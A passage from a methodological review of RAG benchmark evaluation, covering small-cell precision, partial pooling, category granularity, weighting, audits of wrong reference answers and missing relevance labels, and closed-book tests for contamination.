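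Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the test results to estimate the correlation between items that share a passage. On one reading-comprehension test, they were three times as large as the ordinary standard errors. The method works well with many passages but poorly with few. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a test with only ten of them, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from a separate pilot sample worked better. A designer can also reduce the problem by taking one item from each of many passages.

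### Borrowing from the rest of the grid

Instead of treating a small cell on its own, an analyst can combine its score with what the rest of the grid suggests. This is called partial pooling:

estimate = *w* × cell's own score + (1 − *w*) × predicted score

The weight *w* is σ²/(σ² + *d*), where σ² measures how much true cell scores typically differ from their predictions and *d* is the squared standard error of the cell's own score. A cell with many items has a small *d*, so its estimate stays close to its own score.

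Suppose a cell scores 20%, its row and column predict 40%, and true scores typically differ from such predictions by 8 points. With 20 items, the standard error is about 11 points, so *w*, the weight on the cell's own score, is 64/(64 + 121), or 0.35, and the estimate is 33%. With 141 items, the standard error is about 4 points, *w* is 0.8, and the estimate is 24%. Twenty items are therefore too few to conclude that the true score is as low as 20%, but 141 items mostly support that conclusion.

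Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested methods of this kind on the results of Microsoft's model phi-4 on 9,324 questions of 34 types, for which they knew the true scores. They repeatedly drew a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated the accuracy for each type. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used only each type's own score in the sample. Pulling every type's score towards one common average barely reduced the error. It fell to 5.9 points when the method also used how earlier models had done on the questions and which types belonged to the same benchmark. Pooling therefore needs a good prediction to pull the scores towards. In a grid, the row and column averages are a natural starting point, and results from other RAG systems on the same items could improve on them.

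The second dataset was a real grid of users' satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 100, for 21 language models in three kinds of conversation. In one sample, pooling narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of cells with the least precise scores.

A drawback of pooling is that it also pulls the estimates for truly exceptional cells toward the rest. *Knowing When to Stop*, a 2026 paper that favours pooling, warns that a model may excel at one capability and fail at another that looks similar. An analyst should therefore publish the raw scores and item counts alongside the pooled estimates, and write more items for any cell where the raw score and pooled estimate differ a lot.

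### How fine the categories should be

Another way to get more items per cell is to use fewer categories. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, by researchers at Emory University, examines how many are worthwhile. The researchers chose three dimensions of a question: its complexity, the type of answer it needs, and how closely its wording matches the source document. They divided each dimension into two broad categories, then four, then eight. For example, the category "summary or explanation" splits into "condensed summary" and "sentence extraction".

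One study used DataMorgana to write 5,872 questions about web pages, which a system combining a keyword-based retriever with Falcon3-10B then answered. The main score was the similarity in meaning between the system's answer and the reference answer, calculated by an embedding model. The first experiment used 1,600 questions in broad categories, with phrasing as a fourth dimension. Phrasing made the most difference to the score, with a gap of 0.077 between its best and worst categories, and complexity made the least, with a gap of 0.010.

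The second experiment used 3,272 questions to compare the three levels of detail. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the category scores at each level and preferred the level where it was largest.

| Dimension | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Answer type | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

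They concluded that complexity benefits from eight categories and the other two dimensions from four. But smaller categories have noisier averages, which spread out more even if the labels mean nothing. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, sorting 333 questions at random into two groups would produce a spread of about 0.016, and sorting 446 into eight would produce about 0.027. The spread of 0.053 for complexity is well above that, so some of the differences are probably real, but part of the increase may be noise. The drop from 0.044 to 0.037 for answer type could easily be due to chance. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation would show how much spread to expect from chance.

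The paper also checks whether the finer categories divide the broader ones neatly. Its "coherence ratio" divides the spread between sibling categories by the gap between their average and the parent's score, and the paper treats a ratio below 1.0 as a sign of poor structure. Complexity averaged only 0.40, even though it had the largest spread. Splits with a higher ratio tended to have better human agreement on the categories, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and not statistically significant.

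The third experiment was the cross of complexity with wording described earlier:

| | Simple | Complex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording similar to the document | 0.637 | 0.672 | +0.035 |
| Wording distant from it | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.000 |

The researchers call the effects additive, meaning that they don't interact. Yet they also say that complexity stops mattering when the wording is distant, because retrieval has already failed, and that would be an interaction. The data can't settle the question, because four cells of about 250 questions each are still too few to detect an effect of this size. If individual scores again have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the interaction is about 0.05, larger than the observed 0.035.

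### Whether unreliable labels still give a ranking

Two annotators checked 110 of the study's question-answer pairs. They found 98.2% of the reference answers acceptable and 90.9% free of made-up content. They also checked the fine categories on a subset of 60 questions, where agreement was only 28.6%, counting the same category or the same parent as a match.

The eight categories form four pairs, so a random choice would fall under the right parent 25% of the time if the categories were used equally. The researchers instead describe the 28.6% agreement as significantly above 12.5%, which is the chance of picking the same one of eight categories. With 60 questions, the 95% interval around 28.6% runs from about 19% to 41%, so the agreement may be no better than chance. A benchmark's answers can therefore be nearly perfect even when people can't reproduce its category labels.

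The researchers conclude that scores for fine categories have larger effective error bars and that readers should treat them as "relative orderings rather than absolute values". The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because a ranking also needs reliable labels and small samples can easily put close scores in the wrong order.

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 70% on category A and 60% on category B, with 50 questions in each. With correct labels, A would score higher about 85% of the time. If 30% of the questions in each category were mislabeled and belonged to the other, the expected scores would be 67% and 63%, and A would score higher only about two-thirds of the time.

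That example assumes random labelling mistakes, but systematic ones can reverse the order of the scores. Suppose a system correctly answers 50% of true multi-hop questions, 60% of comparisons and 80% of simple lookups. If half the questions labelled multi-hop are really lookups, the multi-hop score is 65%, and multi-hop appears easier than comparison. This is a realistic risk, given how many of AutoQA's two-manual questions did not need both manuals. Adding more questions with the same labelling problem would only make the wrong order look more certain.

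A cell's score may still be useful as an estimate of how well the system does on questions that DataMorgana writes from a particular prompt, whether or not people would give those questions the same label.

### Scores from different kinds of task

Even large cells with correct labels may not be comparable if the scoring method treats some tasks differently. ROUGE-L, for example, penalizes extra words more heavily when the reference answer is short. Suppose a system gives every word of the reference answer in order, then adds ten words of explanation. It scores 0.44 if the reference has four words and 0.89 if it has forty. The short-answer task therefore looks much harder, even though the system did the same thing both times.

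OmniEval's extractive questions usually have short answers, while its long-form questions have long ones. This difference in length may be the only reason Yi-1.5-34B scores highest on long-form questions. Low scores in a row of a ROUGE-L grid can therefore reflect answer length as much as difficulty, as can the task averages in the DeepSeek calculation above. Comparing topics within one task is safer if their reference answers are similar in length.

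Scores based on meaning may have a similar problem. In the Emory study, the retriever did better on questions that needed a short phrase than on those that needed an explanation (a MAP of 0.51 against 0.40), yet the short answers scored lower (0.65 against 0.74). This may be because a long answer on the right subject resembles the reference even when some details are wrong, while a short answer with a wrong detail has little else that matches. A judge model that marks answers as correct or incorrect should be less sensitive to length, but the benchmark would have to report how well the judge agrees with people on each task.

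### Weighting the cells

The choice of weights can change which system wins in OmniEval's own results, as in the earlier bank example. On the human set, Llama has the higher ROUGE-L on four of the five tasks, and DeepSeek has the higher ROUGE-L on the fifth, multi-hop questions. The 70% share of traffic below is invented.

| | Llama3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.25 | 0.31 |
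| Average of the other four tasks | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Overall, equal weight for each task | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Overall, 70% multi-hop and the rest shared equally | 0.28 | 0.30 |

DeepSeek leads once multi-hop questions exceed about 55% of the traffic. ROUGE-L is a poor basis for choosing between these models, but the arithmetic is the same for any score. When Kawano and colleagues averaged errors over categories, they weighted every task type equally on the benchmark but weighted the satisfaction data by traffic, reasoning that an error matters in proportion to the traffic it affects.

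Unequal weights also reduce precision if they give more weight to cells with few items. At 44% accuracy, the whole human set has a margin of about 2.3 points when each task counts equally. If 70% of the weight falls on its 312 multi-hop items, the margin rises to 3.9 points, about the same as for 610 equally weighted items. A company that knows its traffic should therefore put more items in the cells its customers use most.

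Changing the mix of items also changes the average, even when the system stays the same. Qiu showed this with 500 mathematics problems in 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Scores varied nearly three times as much between samples when the mix changed as when it stayed fixed. If OmniEval adds items disproportionately to easy cells and its designers don't keep the weights fixed, later systems will score higher without being any better.

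## Audits of wrong reference answers and missing relevance labels

Adding items to a benchmark makes its scores more precise but doesn't correct wrong reference answers. Several groups have audited published benchmarks to measure how many labels are wrong and how much correcting them changes the scores.

### Kinds of label error

The examples in this table again use the Harbour Bond Fund, which charges 1.5% for selling within seven days, 0.5% up to thirty days and nothing after that.

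| Error | Example | Effect on a good system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The key says 1.5% for a sale after ten days | It loses the point for answering 0.5% |
| Incomplete answer | The question asks for all the fees, but the key omits that later sales are free | A full answer seems to add an unsupported claim |
| Several valid answers | "What is the fee for selling early?" | It loses the point if it reads "early" differently from the key |
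| Unanswerable question | The key gives a minimum investment that no document mentions | It loses the point for replying that the documents don't say |
| Wrong source page | The key points to page 12, but the fees are on page 14 | Its retriever loses the point even if the answer is right |
| Unmarked relevant passage | A fee notice repeats the fees, but only the prospectus counts as relevant | Its retriever gets no credit for finding the notice |

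Most of these problems occur in MMLongBench-Doc, a set of 1,082 questions about long PDF files. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changed 106 of its annotations. One reference answer gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the figure should have been negative. One question asked for a company's "total debt" when the filing listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately, so several totals were defensible. Zhang changed the question in 38 cases, often because it could be read in more than one way.

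The benchmark's answer key was also inconsistent when a question asked about something that wasn't on the page. For one brochure, it gave 0 for the number of dogs and cats on one page but "Not answerable" for the number of people in sunglasses on another. A system that always answers "none" or always declines in such cases would therefore be marked wrong on one of the two questions.

### A second page with the same fact

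One MMLongBench-Doc question asks for the largest percentage of voters who thought a campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The marked source is a chart on page 7, which gives the answer as 92%. The same figure also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A retriever that returns page 34 first has found the answer, but the benchmark scores it as a miss.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in a sample of 154 usable questions from this benchmark and found an exact copy outside the marked evidence for 19.5% of them. Anthropic's Claude did the labelling, and two people independently reviewed a smaller set. They confirmed nearly all the copies but also found some that Claude had missed, so the true share may be closer to a third. In a larger sample, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy, because companies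 repeat the same figure in several statements.

For the 46 questions with a copy on another page, Yuan and colleagues calculated how often each retriever put a correct page first:

| Retriever | Only the marked page counts | Any page that states the fact counts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| E5 (similarity of text) | 19.6% | 39.1% |
| ColPali (page images) | 37.0% | 54.3% |
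| ColQwen2 (page images) | 43.5% | 56.5% |

The missing labels lower every score, but some more than others. ColQwen2's lead over BM25 shrinks from 24 points to 13 when copies count as correct. Over all 208 questions, including those without copies, the scores rise by only 3 to 5 points. Wrong page labels lower scores by another 5 to 10 points, so they are the larger problem on this benchmark. *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025) also describes an inspection of 50 apparent errors by one retriever on this benchmark. In many of these cases, the retrieved page did answer the question.

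Missing labels can also change rankings. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems on MMDocRAG, a benchmark that compares the passages a system cites with a marked list. Among the 65 better systems, giving credit for exact copies reversed 11.4% of the pairwise orderings (Kendall's tau of 0.77). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th place to 19th, while a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring favoured systems that cited many passages, since they were more likely to include every marked one. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited two or fewer per question, which was often enough to support the answer.

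Machine-written items are especially likely to lack relevance labels, because the pipeline usually marks only the passage it used to write the question. OmniEval does this, and some of its passages overlap, so its retrieval scores are probably too low. Łajewska, Kostric and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG*, which used 100 questions from DataMorgana, each with at most two marked passages. Their scoring tool took its list of expected facts from those passages alone. When they read the answers, they found that other relevant passages clearly supported some of the low-scoring ones.

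A passage marked relevant can even be worse than an unmarked one. In MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, the passage marked relevant to a question about the establishment of professional ice hockey gives the year as 1997. According to *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), the correct year is 1917, and it appears in a passage treated as irrelevant.

### Better retrievers and false misses

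Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied how the problem of missing relevance labels changes as retrieval improves. They ran four retrievers on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of conversations, and kept the top five documents for each question. When none of the five was labelled relevant, they used a judge model to check whether the documents still contained the answer. The judge found the answer in 28% of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest.

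One benchmark question is why glucose meters react only to glucose. The retriever found a document with a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose. The benchmark counts this document as irrelevant, even though the document labeled relevant contains the same passage word for word.

Missing labels don't necessarily lower a strong retriever's score more than a weak one's. When a strong retriever fails to find the marked document, the miss is often false, meaning it found something just as good, but it has far fewer apparent misses overall. The weakest retriever found no marked document for 71.6% of questions and the strongest for 18.4%, so false misses affected about 20% of all questions for the weakest and 13% for the strongest. The two weaker retrievers in the table above also gained most from the correction.

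The relevance labels are much less reliable for explaining why a strong system failed. This matters when a benchmark tests whether the answering model admits that it lacks the information. If the benchmark expects a refusal whenever the marked document was not retrieved, it will mostly reward the model for refusing questions that the retrieved text could answer. With the strongest retriever, the judge found that only 10% of the contexts without a marked document lacked the answer, excluding borderline cases. A second judge put the figure at 21%.

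Judges can be too lenient, so Kochergin and Konovalov also gave the documents to a small answering model, Qwen3-4B. Across three of the retrievers, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions that the judge called false misses and 23% to 30% of those that the judge called real misses. With no documents, it correctly answered 1% of the false-miss questions. The judge therefore made some mistakes, but most of the misses it called false do seem to be false.

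Yuan and colleagues recommend storing every location that supports a fact. Finding these locations automatically is hard because the same figure, such as 41%, can mean different things in different places. When they tried matching numbers and phrases, only 21% of the matches were correct. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of internal company documents, instead updates its labels during scoring when the evidence supports a change. This corrects errors as they come up, but scores from before and after a change are not strictly comparable.

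### A clinical benchmark with machine-made answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate standard medical scores from a written case history. GPT-3.5 matched patients to 55 calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic. The benchmark's creators reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) audited the items again in three stages.

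They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check each stored answer, along with the facts and formula behind it, five times. They counted an item as a likely error if at least four checks found a clinically significant problem. This flagged 279 items, or 26.6%. In one, GPT-4 had apparently recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. In a third, the answer included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

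Next, Gemini worked out all the answers again without seeing the stored ones. Its five attempts agreed well enough to produce a new label for 887 items, and the new label differed from the old by more than 5% on 220 of them. On another 66, Gemini responded that the case history didn't allow an answer. These 286 disputed items are 27.3% of the test.

Physicians answered 50 of the disputed items without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%).

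Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original labels are probably wrong. "At least" is too strong, because some of the disagreements are Gemini's mistakes. If the original label is right in 20% of disputed cases, about 229 of the 286 disputed labels are wrong, or 22% of the test. The physicians also mainly reviewed the largest disagreements, and only one physician judged each item. But some of the 160 items that Gemini couldn't settle probably have wrong labels too. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% adds little support for the estimate, since the same model produced both figures and may have flagged different items each time. In a separate review, clinicians recommended removing only 10.3% of the items.

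Some items have no single right answer. Many case histories cover weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission or at discharge. Rules also change over time. For comparing opioid doses, the multiplier for a daily methadone dose above 60 mg was 12 in older US guidance and is 4.7 in the current guidance, so a patient on 70 mg scores 840 under the older guidance and 329 under the current one. Finance items have the same problem because fees and tax rules change from year to year.

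Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Some of that gain could come from mistakes these models share with Gemini, but the physicians' answers suggest that most of it is real.

Wrong labels do more damage when developers train on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original labels and one on new labels. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38.4% on the 50 items with physicians' answers, and the second averaged 51.9%. OmniEval also provides about 3,500 synthetic items for training, and nobody has corrected them.

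### A database benchmark with human-made answers

People also make many mistakes when they write test items. BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. People wrote its questions and reference queries, and experts reviewed them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still found faults in 263 of the 498 items (52.8%) in a widely used subset. An AI agent suggested possible errors, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. The figure includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. In one item, the annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten.

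To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took a random sample of 100 items from BIRD's full development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. The relative changes in the systems' scores ranged from −7% to 31%. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh. Some systems moved nine places. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32.

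With 100 items and many similar scores, another sample could produce quite different changes in rank, but one system's gain of 19 points is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also reworded 19 questions and corrected the background notes for 17 items, so the new scores reflect those changes as well as the better answer key.

On two of the questions, wrong reference answers rewarded a mistake. The annotators forgot to include an instruction in their reference queries to count each entry only once, so the queries could count duplicates. CHESS included the instruction and lost both points, while another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left it out and gained both.

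### Page numbers from an older file

A correct key can also become wrong later. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four optional features of a RAG system with 24 questions about five public documents. A second annotator looked up the relevant pages without seeing the recorded ones, and the two sets didn't match. For instance, the recorded page for the definition of personal data in the EU's data protection law was 33, but the definition was on page 3.

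The recorded pages were wrong for four of the five documents. Chong thinks the most likely cause is that newer editions replaced the files after the original annotation. One document contains a notice of a later amendment, but Chong had not logged the annotation date and couldn't confirm which came first.

Correcting the page numbers mattered most for a feature that searches a document's table of contents and loads whole sections. With the old page numbers, this feature had found a relevant page for 5 of the 24 questions, and for none in three of the eight categories. Chong had concluded that it worked selectively, on questions that depend on a document's structure. With the corrected page numbers, it succeeded on 15 questions, including some in every category. Its success rate on exhaustive lists rose from 0% to 100%, so Chong withdrew the conclusion.

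The main results on answer quality didn't change, because a judge model had scored the answers against reference answers, not page numbers. But the audit also found that two reference answers came from internal documents outside the public corpus. Leaving out those two questions moved another feature's effect from just short of statistical significance to just past it. Chong has since published the exact files along with the questions, so later users can check the page numbers against the same text.

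### Why suspicious items don't give an error rate

Zhang's 106 changes amount to 9.8% of MMLongBench-Doc, but that isn't the benchmark's error rate. Zhang found the errors mainly by reviewing questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This is an efficient way to find wrong reference answers, but it misses questions where the system gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

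Suppose 150 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and the system repeats the wrong answer on 50 of them. Those 50 items get full marks, so an audit that reviews only items scored zero will miss them. Even if it finds every other error, the total is only 100, which suggests an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 15%. If the system scored zero on 400 items, dividing the 100 errors by the 400 items reviewed would give 25%, which is also wrong.

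Corrections chosen this way also favour the system that prompted them, because they remove the errors that lowered its score and leave the ones that raised it. Zhang reviewed some question types more fully, but not those asking for counts or lists, where about 95 disputes remain open. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of retrieval from documents that exist in several versions, includes an audit of 120 reference answers in total, drawn at random from every category of question. Two annotators found that 3.3% were wrong or only partly correct, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 8.3%. A designer with a limited budget can check a random sample to estimate the error rate and use disagreements with strong systems to find more errors to fix.

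### How wrong keys change a score

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key. On the other items, the system's accuracy is *a*. On an item with a wrong key, the system gets the point only if it gives the same wrong answer, which happens with probability *r*. The score is therefore:

observed accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *er*

In this invented example, a tenth of the keys are wrong:

| | System A | System B |
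|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly keyed items (*a*) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Chance of repeating a wrong key (*r*) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Points from correct keys (0.9 × *a*) | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Points from wrong keys (0.1 × *r*) | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.820 | 0.834 |

System B ranks first although it is less accurate than System A. The real gap may be larger than the four points between 0.90 and 0.86. B repeats the wrong answer on 60% of the items with wrong reference answers, so it can be right on at most 40% of them. That limits its true accuracy to at most 81.4%, while A's could be as high as 90%.

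If both systems had the same *r*, wrong keys would bring their scores closer together but leave the order unchanged. The order reverses only if the difference in *r* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the difference in *a*. In this example, the threshold is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, and the actual difference is 0.50. A large difference in *r* could arise if one answering model tends to misread documents the same way as the authoring model. Researchers have tested this possibility by letting models write their own exams.

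Wrong keys matter more as systems improve. If 10% of the keys are wrong (*e* = 0.10), a system that is right half the time and never repeats a wrong key loses 55% of the points, and wrong keys account for less than a fifth of that loss. A system with an accuracy (*a*) of 0.98 that also never repeats a wrong key loses only 11.8%, and wrong keys account for 85% of it, so an engineer who studies its failures will mostly be reading mistakes in the benchmark. The differences between strong systems are also small, so a modest difference in *r*, the rate at which a system repeats wrong keys, can reverse their ranking. If two systems have accuracies of 0.98 and 0.96, the less accurate one scores higher when its *r* is more than 0.18 above the other's.

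MedCalc-Bench seems to have reached this point. The old and new labels agree on 601 of the 887 relabelled items, so a system that matched every new label would have scored only 68% against the old ones. The four models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%, which left almost no room for a better model to show an improvement. A score well above such a limit would be a warning sign, because if a tenth of the labels are wrong, a system that scores 95% must have matched at least half of the wrong ones.

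## Closed-book tests for contamination

A question with a correct reference answer is still a poor test of retrieval if the answering model can answer it from training alone. Researchers look for such questions with a closed-book test, in which the model answers without any documents.

Suppose a retriever finds the right passage for a share *r* of the questions. The answering model is always right when it has the passage, and it knows a share *k* of the answers anyway. The system's score is then:

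score = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*

If the answering model cannot answer any of the questions closed-book, retrievers that succeed on 80% and 60% of questions score 80% and 60%. If it can answer half of them closed-book, the scores rise to 90% and 80%, which halves the difference. The order can reverse when the systems use different answering models. The better retriever scores 82% with a model that can answer 10% of the questions closed-book, while the worse one scores 84% with a model that can answer 60%.

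### How a model comes to know the answer

| Route | What was in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item | The question and its reference answer | The benchmark's own files, copied from a public website |
| The source document | The passage behind the question | The Harbour Bond Fund's prospectus |
| A well-known fact | Many other texts that state the same thing | Bond prices usually fall when interest rates rise |

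Writing new questions prevents only the first kind of contamination. If the prospectus has been on the fund company's website for years, a model may have learned the fees from it before anyone wrote a question about them.

Do and colleagues built the IRB question set from citations in a copy of Wikipedia dated 29 September 2025. GPT-5 had come out in August, so the questions can't have been in its training data. Without documents, it still answered 48.4% of the questions whose evidence dated from 2024 and 30.4% of those with evidence from 2025, excluding false-premise questions.

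The drop suggests that GPT-5 was trained on more of the 2024 sources, but this can't fully explain it. Llama-3.3-70B's score also fell, from 16.7% to 10.1%, even though its training data ends in 2023 and includes neither year's sources. The 2024 questions were therefore probably easier to guess or depended more on older facts.

Guessing can also look like contamination. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) has 1,604 questions about invented criminal, medical and financial case files, which no model could have seen. Three models tried each question without the files and were told to abstain if unsure. On 190 questions (11.8%), at least two of the three answered correctly.

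A closed-book test can't show whether a model has memorized the test question or knows the fact independently. *LastingBench* (2025) adds tests that keep the documents and change the question. A model is probably relying on memory if it answers the original question but fails a rephrased version, or if it gives the old answer to a question that now contradicts it. Failure on a rephrased version points most clearly to a memorized question, because a model that knows the fact should cope with new wording.

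All three routes make an item less useful for testing retrieval, but they affect a bank's customers differently. A model that understands bond prices will give them better answers, and so will one that remembers a prospectus whose fees haven't changed. Memorising a test item improves only the model's test score.

### After the items are public

Once a benchmark is published, any model trained later can learn its contents without anyone intending it, because developers collect web text on a huge scale. The model's score then rises even if retrieval has not improved.

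OmniEval's synthetic training items raise a similar problem. A model trained on them learns how GPT-4 phrases questions and answers, which may improve its test score without helping it answer customers. It may also learn some of the facts being tested, because the pipeline can write several items from one passage. If the Harbour passage supplied a training item about the whole fee schedule and a test item about selling after ten days, the training item would contain the answer to the test item. Wang and colleagues don't report whether they kept all the items from a passage on the same side of the split. Doing so would prevent this overlap, and a leaderboard could mark the systems that used the training items.

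### Two measures and a method

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, propose two measures of whether a benchmark depends on retrieval:

- **Leakage error** is closed-book accuracy. Lower is better.
- **Answerability accuracy** is accuracy with the right passages minus closed-book accuracy. Higher is better, because it shows how much perfect retrieval could add.

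GPT-5 was tested on 74 questions from HotpotQA, a human-written set that requires facts from several Wikipedia passages. It answered 37 of them without any passages, for a leakage error of 0.500. With the right passages it answered 62, or 0.838, so the answerability accuracy was 0.838 − 0.500 = 0.338.

Liu and colleagues' program, SeedRG, rewrites such questions so that models can't answer them from memory. It works in four steps:

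1. A language model extracts a reasoning graph from the question and its passages. The graph has names as its points and the relations between them as its links.
2. The model replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as a band with another band. It makes the same change in the question, the passages and the answer.
3. The program extracts the graph again and discards the item if the structure has changed.
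4. A language model tries the new question three times without the passages. If any attempt contains the answer, the program rejects the item and tries other names.

One original question asks for the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer, and the answer is Italian-Scottish. In the SeedRG version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer is Galician-Welsh.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also tried direct generation. They showed a model an example and asked it to write a new question, with passages and an answer, that used different names and could not be answered without the passages. In one case the model wrote a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Pan's Labyrinth*, which many models can answer from memory. The results below also cover WikiHop, another multi-passage set, and QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

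| Dataset and model | Leakage error: original | Direct | SeedRG | Answerability: original | Direct | SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.459 | 0.310 | 0.135 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.595 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.311 | 0.180 | 0.041 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 0.629 | 0.390 | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.330 | 0.457 |
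| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.386 | 0.420 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.460 | 0.657 |
| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.414 | 0.380 | 0.514 |
| QASC, GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.320 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.410 | 0.710 |
| QASC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.820 | 0.530 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.290 | 0.690 |
| QASC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.770 | 0.380 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.380 | 0.760 |

SeedRG clearly reduces closed-book accuracy. On QASC, accuracy falls close to the 0.125 expected from random guessing among eight options. Directly asking a model to write questions that need the passages is much less effective. On WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5's closed-book accuracy was higher on these questions than on the originals.

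### What else SeedRG changed

Liu and colleagues report that SeedRG reduces leakage by at least 78%. This holds for seven of the nine model-dataset pairs in the table, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the reduction is 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. The claim fits the averages over the three models, which are 85% for HotpotQA, 79% for WikiHop and 80% for QASC. Liu and colleagues also write that SeedRG consistently has the highest answerability accuracy, but this is not true for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA.

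A more serious concern is that the questions may have become harder or worse. Accuracy with the right passages, which is the sum of the two measures, falls from 0.838 to 0.432 for GPT-5 on HotpotQA, or from 62 correct answers to 32. It also falls for the other eight pairs, though by only 6 to 13 points on QASC.

Some fall is to be expected, because GPT-5 could no longer fall back on memory. A rough correction is to divide answerability accuracy by the share of questions the model missed closed-book. If the model keeps everything it knew, this gives its success rate on the questions it didn't know:

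- Original HotpotQA: 0.338 / 0.500 = 0.68
- SeedRG version: 0.418 / 0.986 = 0.42

The loss of memory therefore only partly explains the fall. On HotpotQA, the corrected rate also drops by 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On QASC, however, it barely changes for Gemini and rises for GPT-5.

One possible cause of the drop in accuracy is faulty replacement, where the new names leave the passages inconsistent or the reference answer wrong. Another is that the original questions required background knowledge that no passage supplied, such as which country a city is in, and a model can't have that knowledge about an invented city. A human check of the new items could show which of these happened, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. They show that rewiring the links in a graph lowers accuracy, and they argue that the structure governs difficulty. But SeedRG kept the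 structure almost unchanged on average and accuracy still fell sharply on HotpotQA, so other factors must also matter.

The paper's last claim is that SeedRG reveals differences between RAG systems that the original questions hide. With GPT-5 on HotpotQA, the gap between the best and worst of four systems grows from 3 points to 18. But on WikiHop the gap shrinks for all three models, from 19 points to 10 for GPT-5. In the full results, HippoRAG already leads two other systems on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with every model, although the paper presents that lead as visible only with SeedRG.

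### OmniEval without its corpus

Wang and colleagues ran their own closed-book test. The table shows judged accuracy with no documents and with the best retriever. The gains are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Answering model | Synthetic set: closed-book | With retrieval | Gain | Human set: closed-book | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.379 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.341 | 0.448 | 0.107 |
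| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.359 | 0.410 | 0.051 | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.093 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.116 | 0.286 | 0.443 | 0.157 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.157 | 0.340 | 0.183 | 0.146 | 0.337 | 0.191 |

On the synthetic set, Qwen2.5-72B's closed-book score is 88% of its score with retrieval, which suggests that many of the questions test retrieval only weakly for this model. The gain from retrieval is about twice as large on the human set, perhaps because the annotators removed vague questions and corrected wrong answers, though the mix of tasks also differs.

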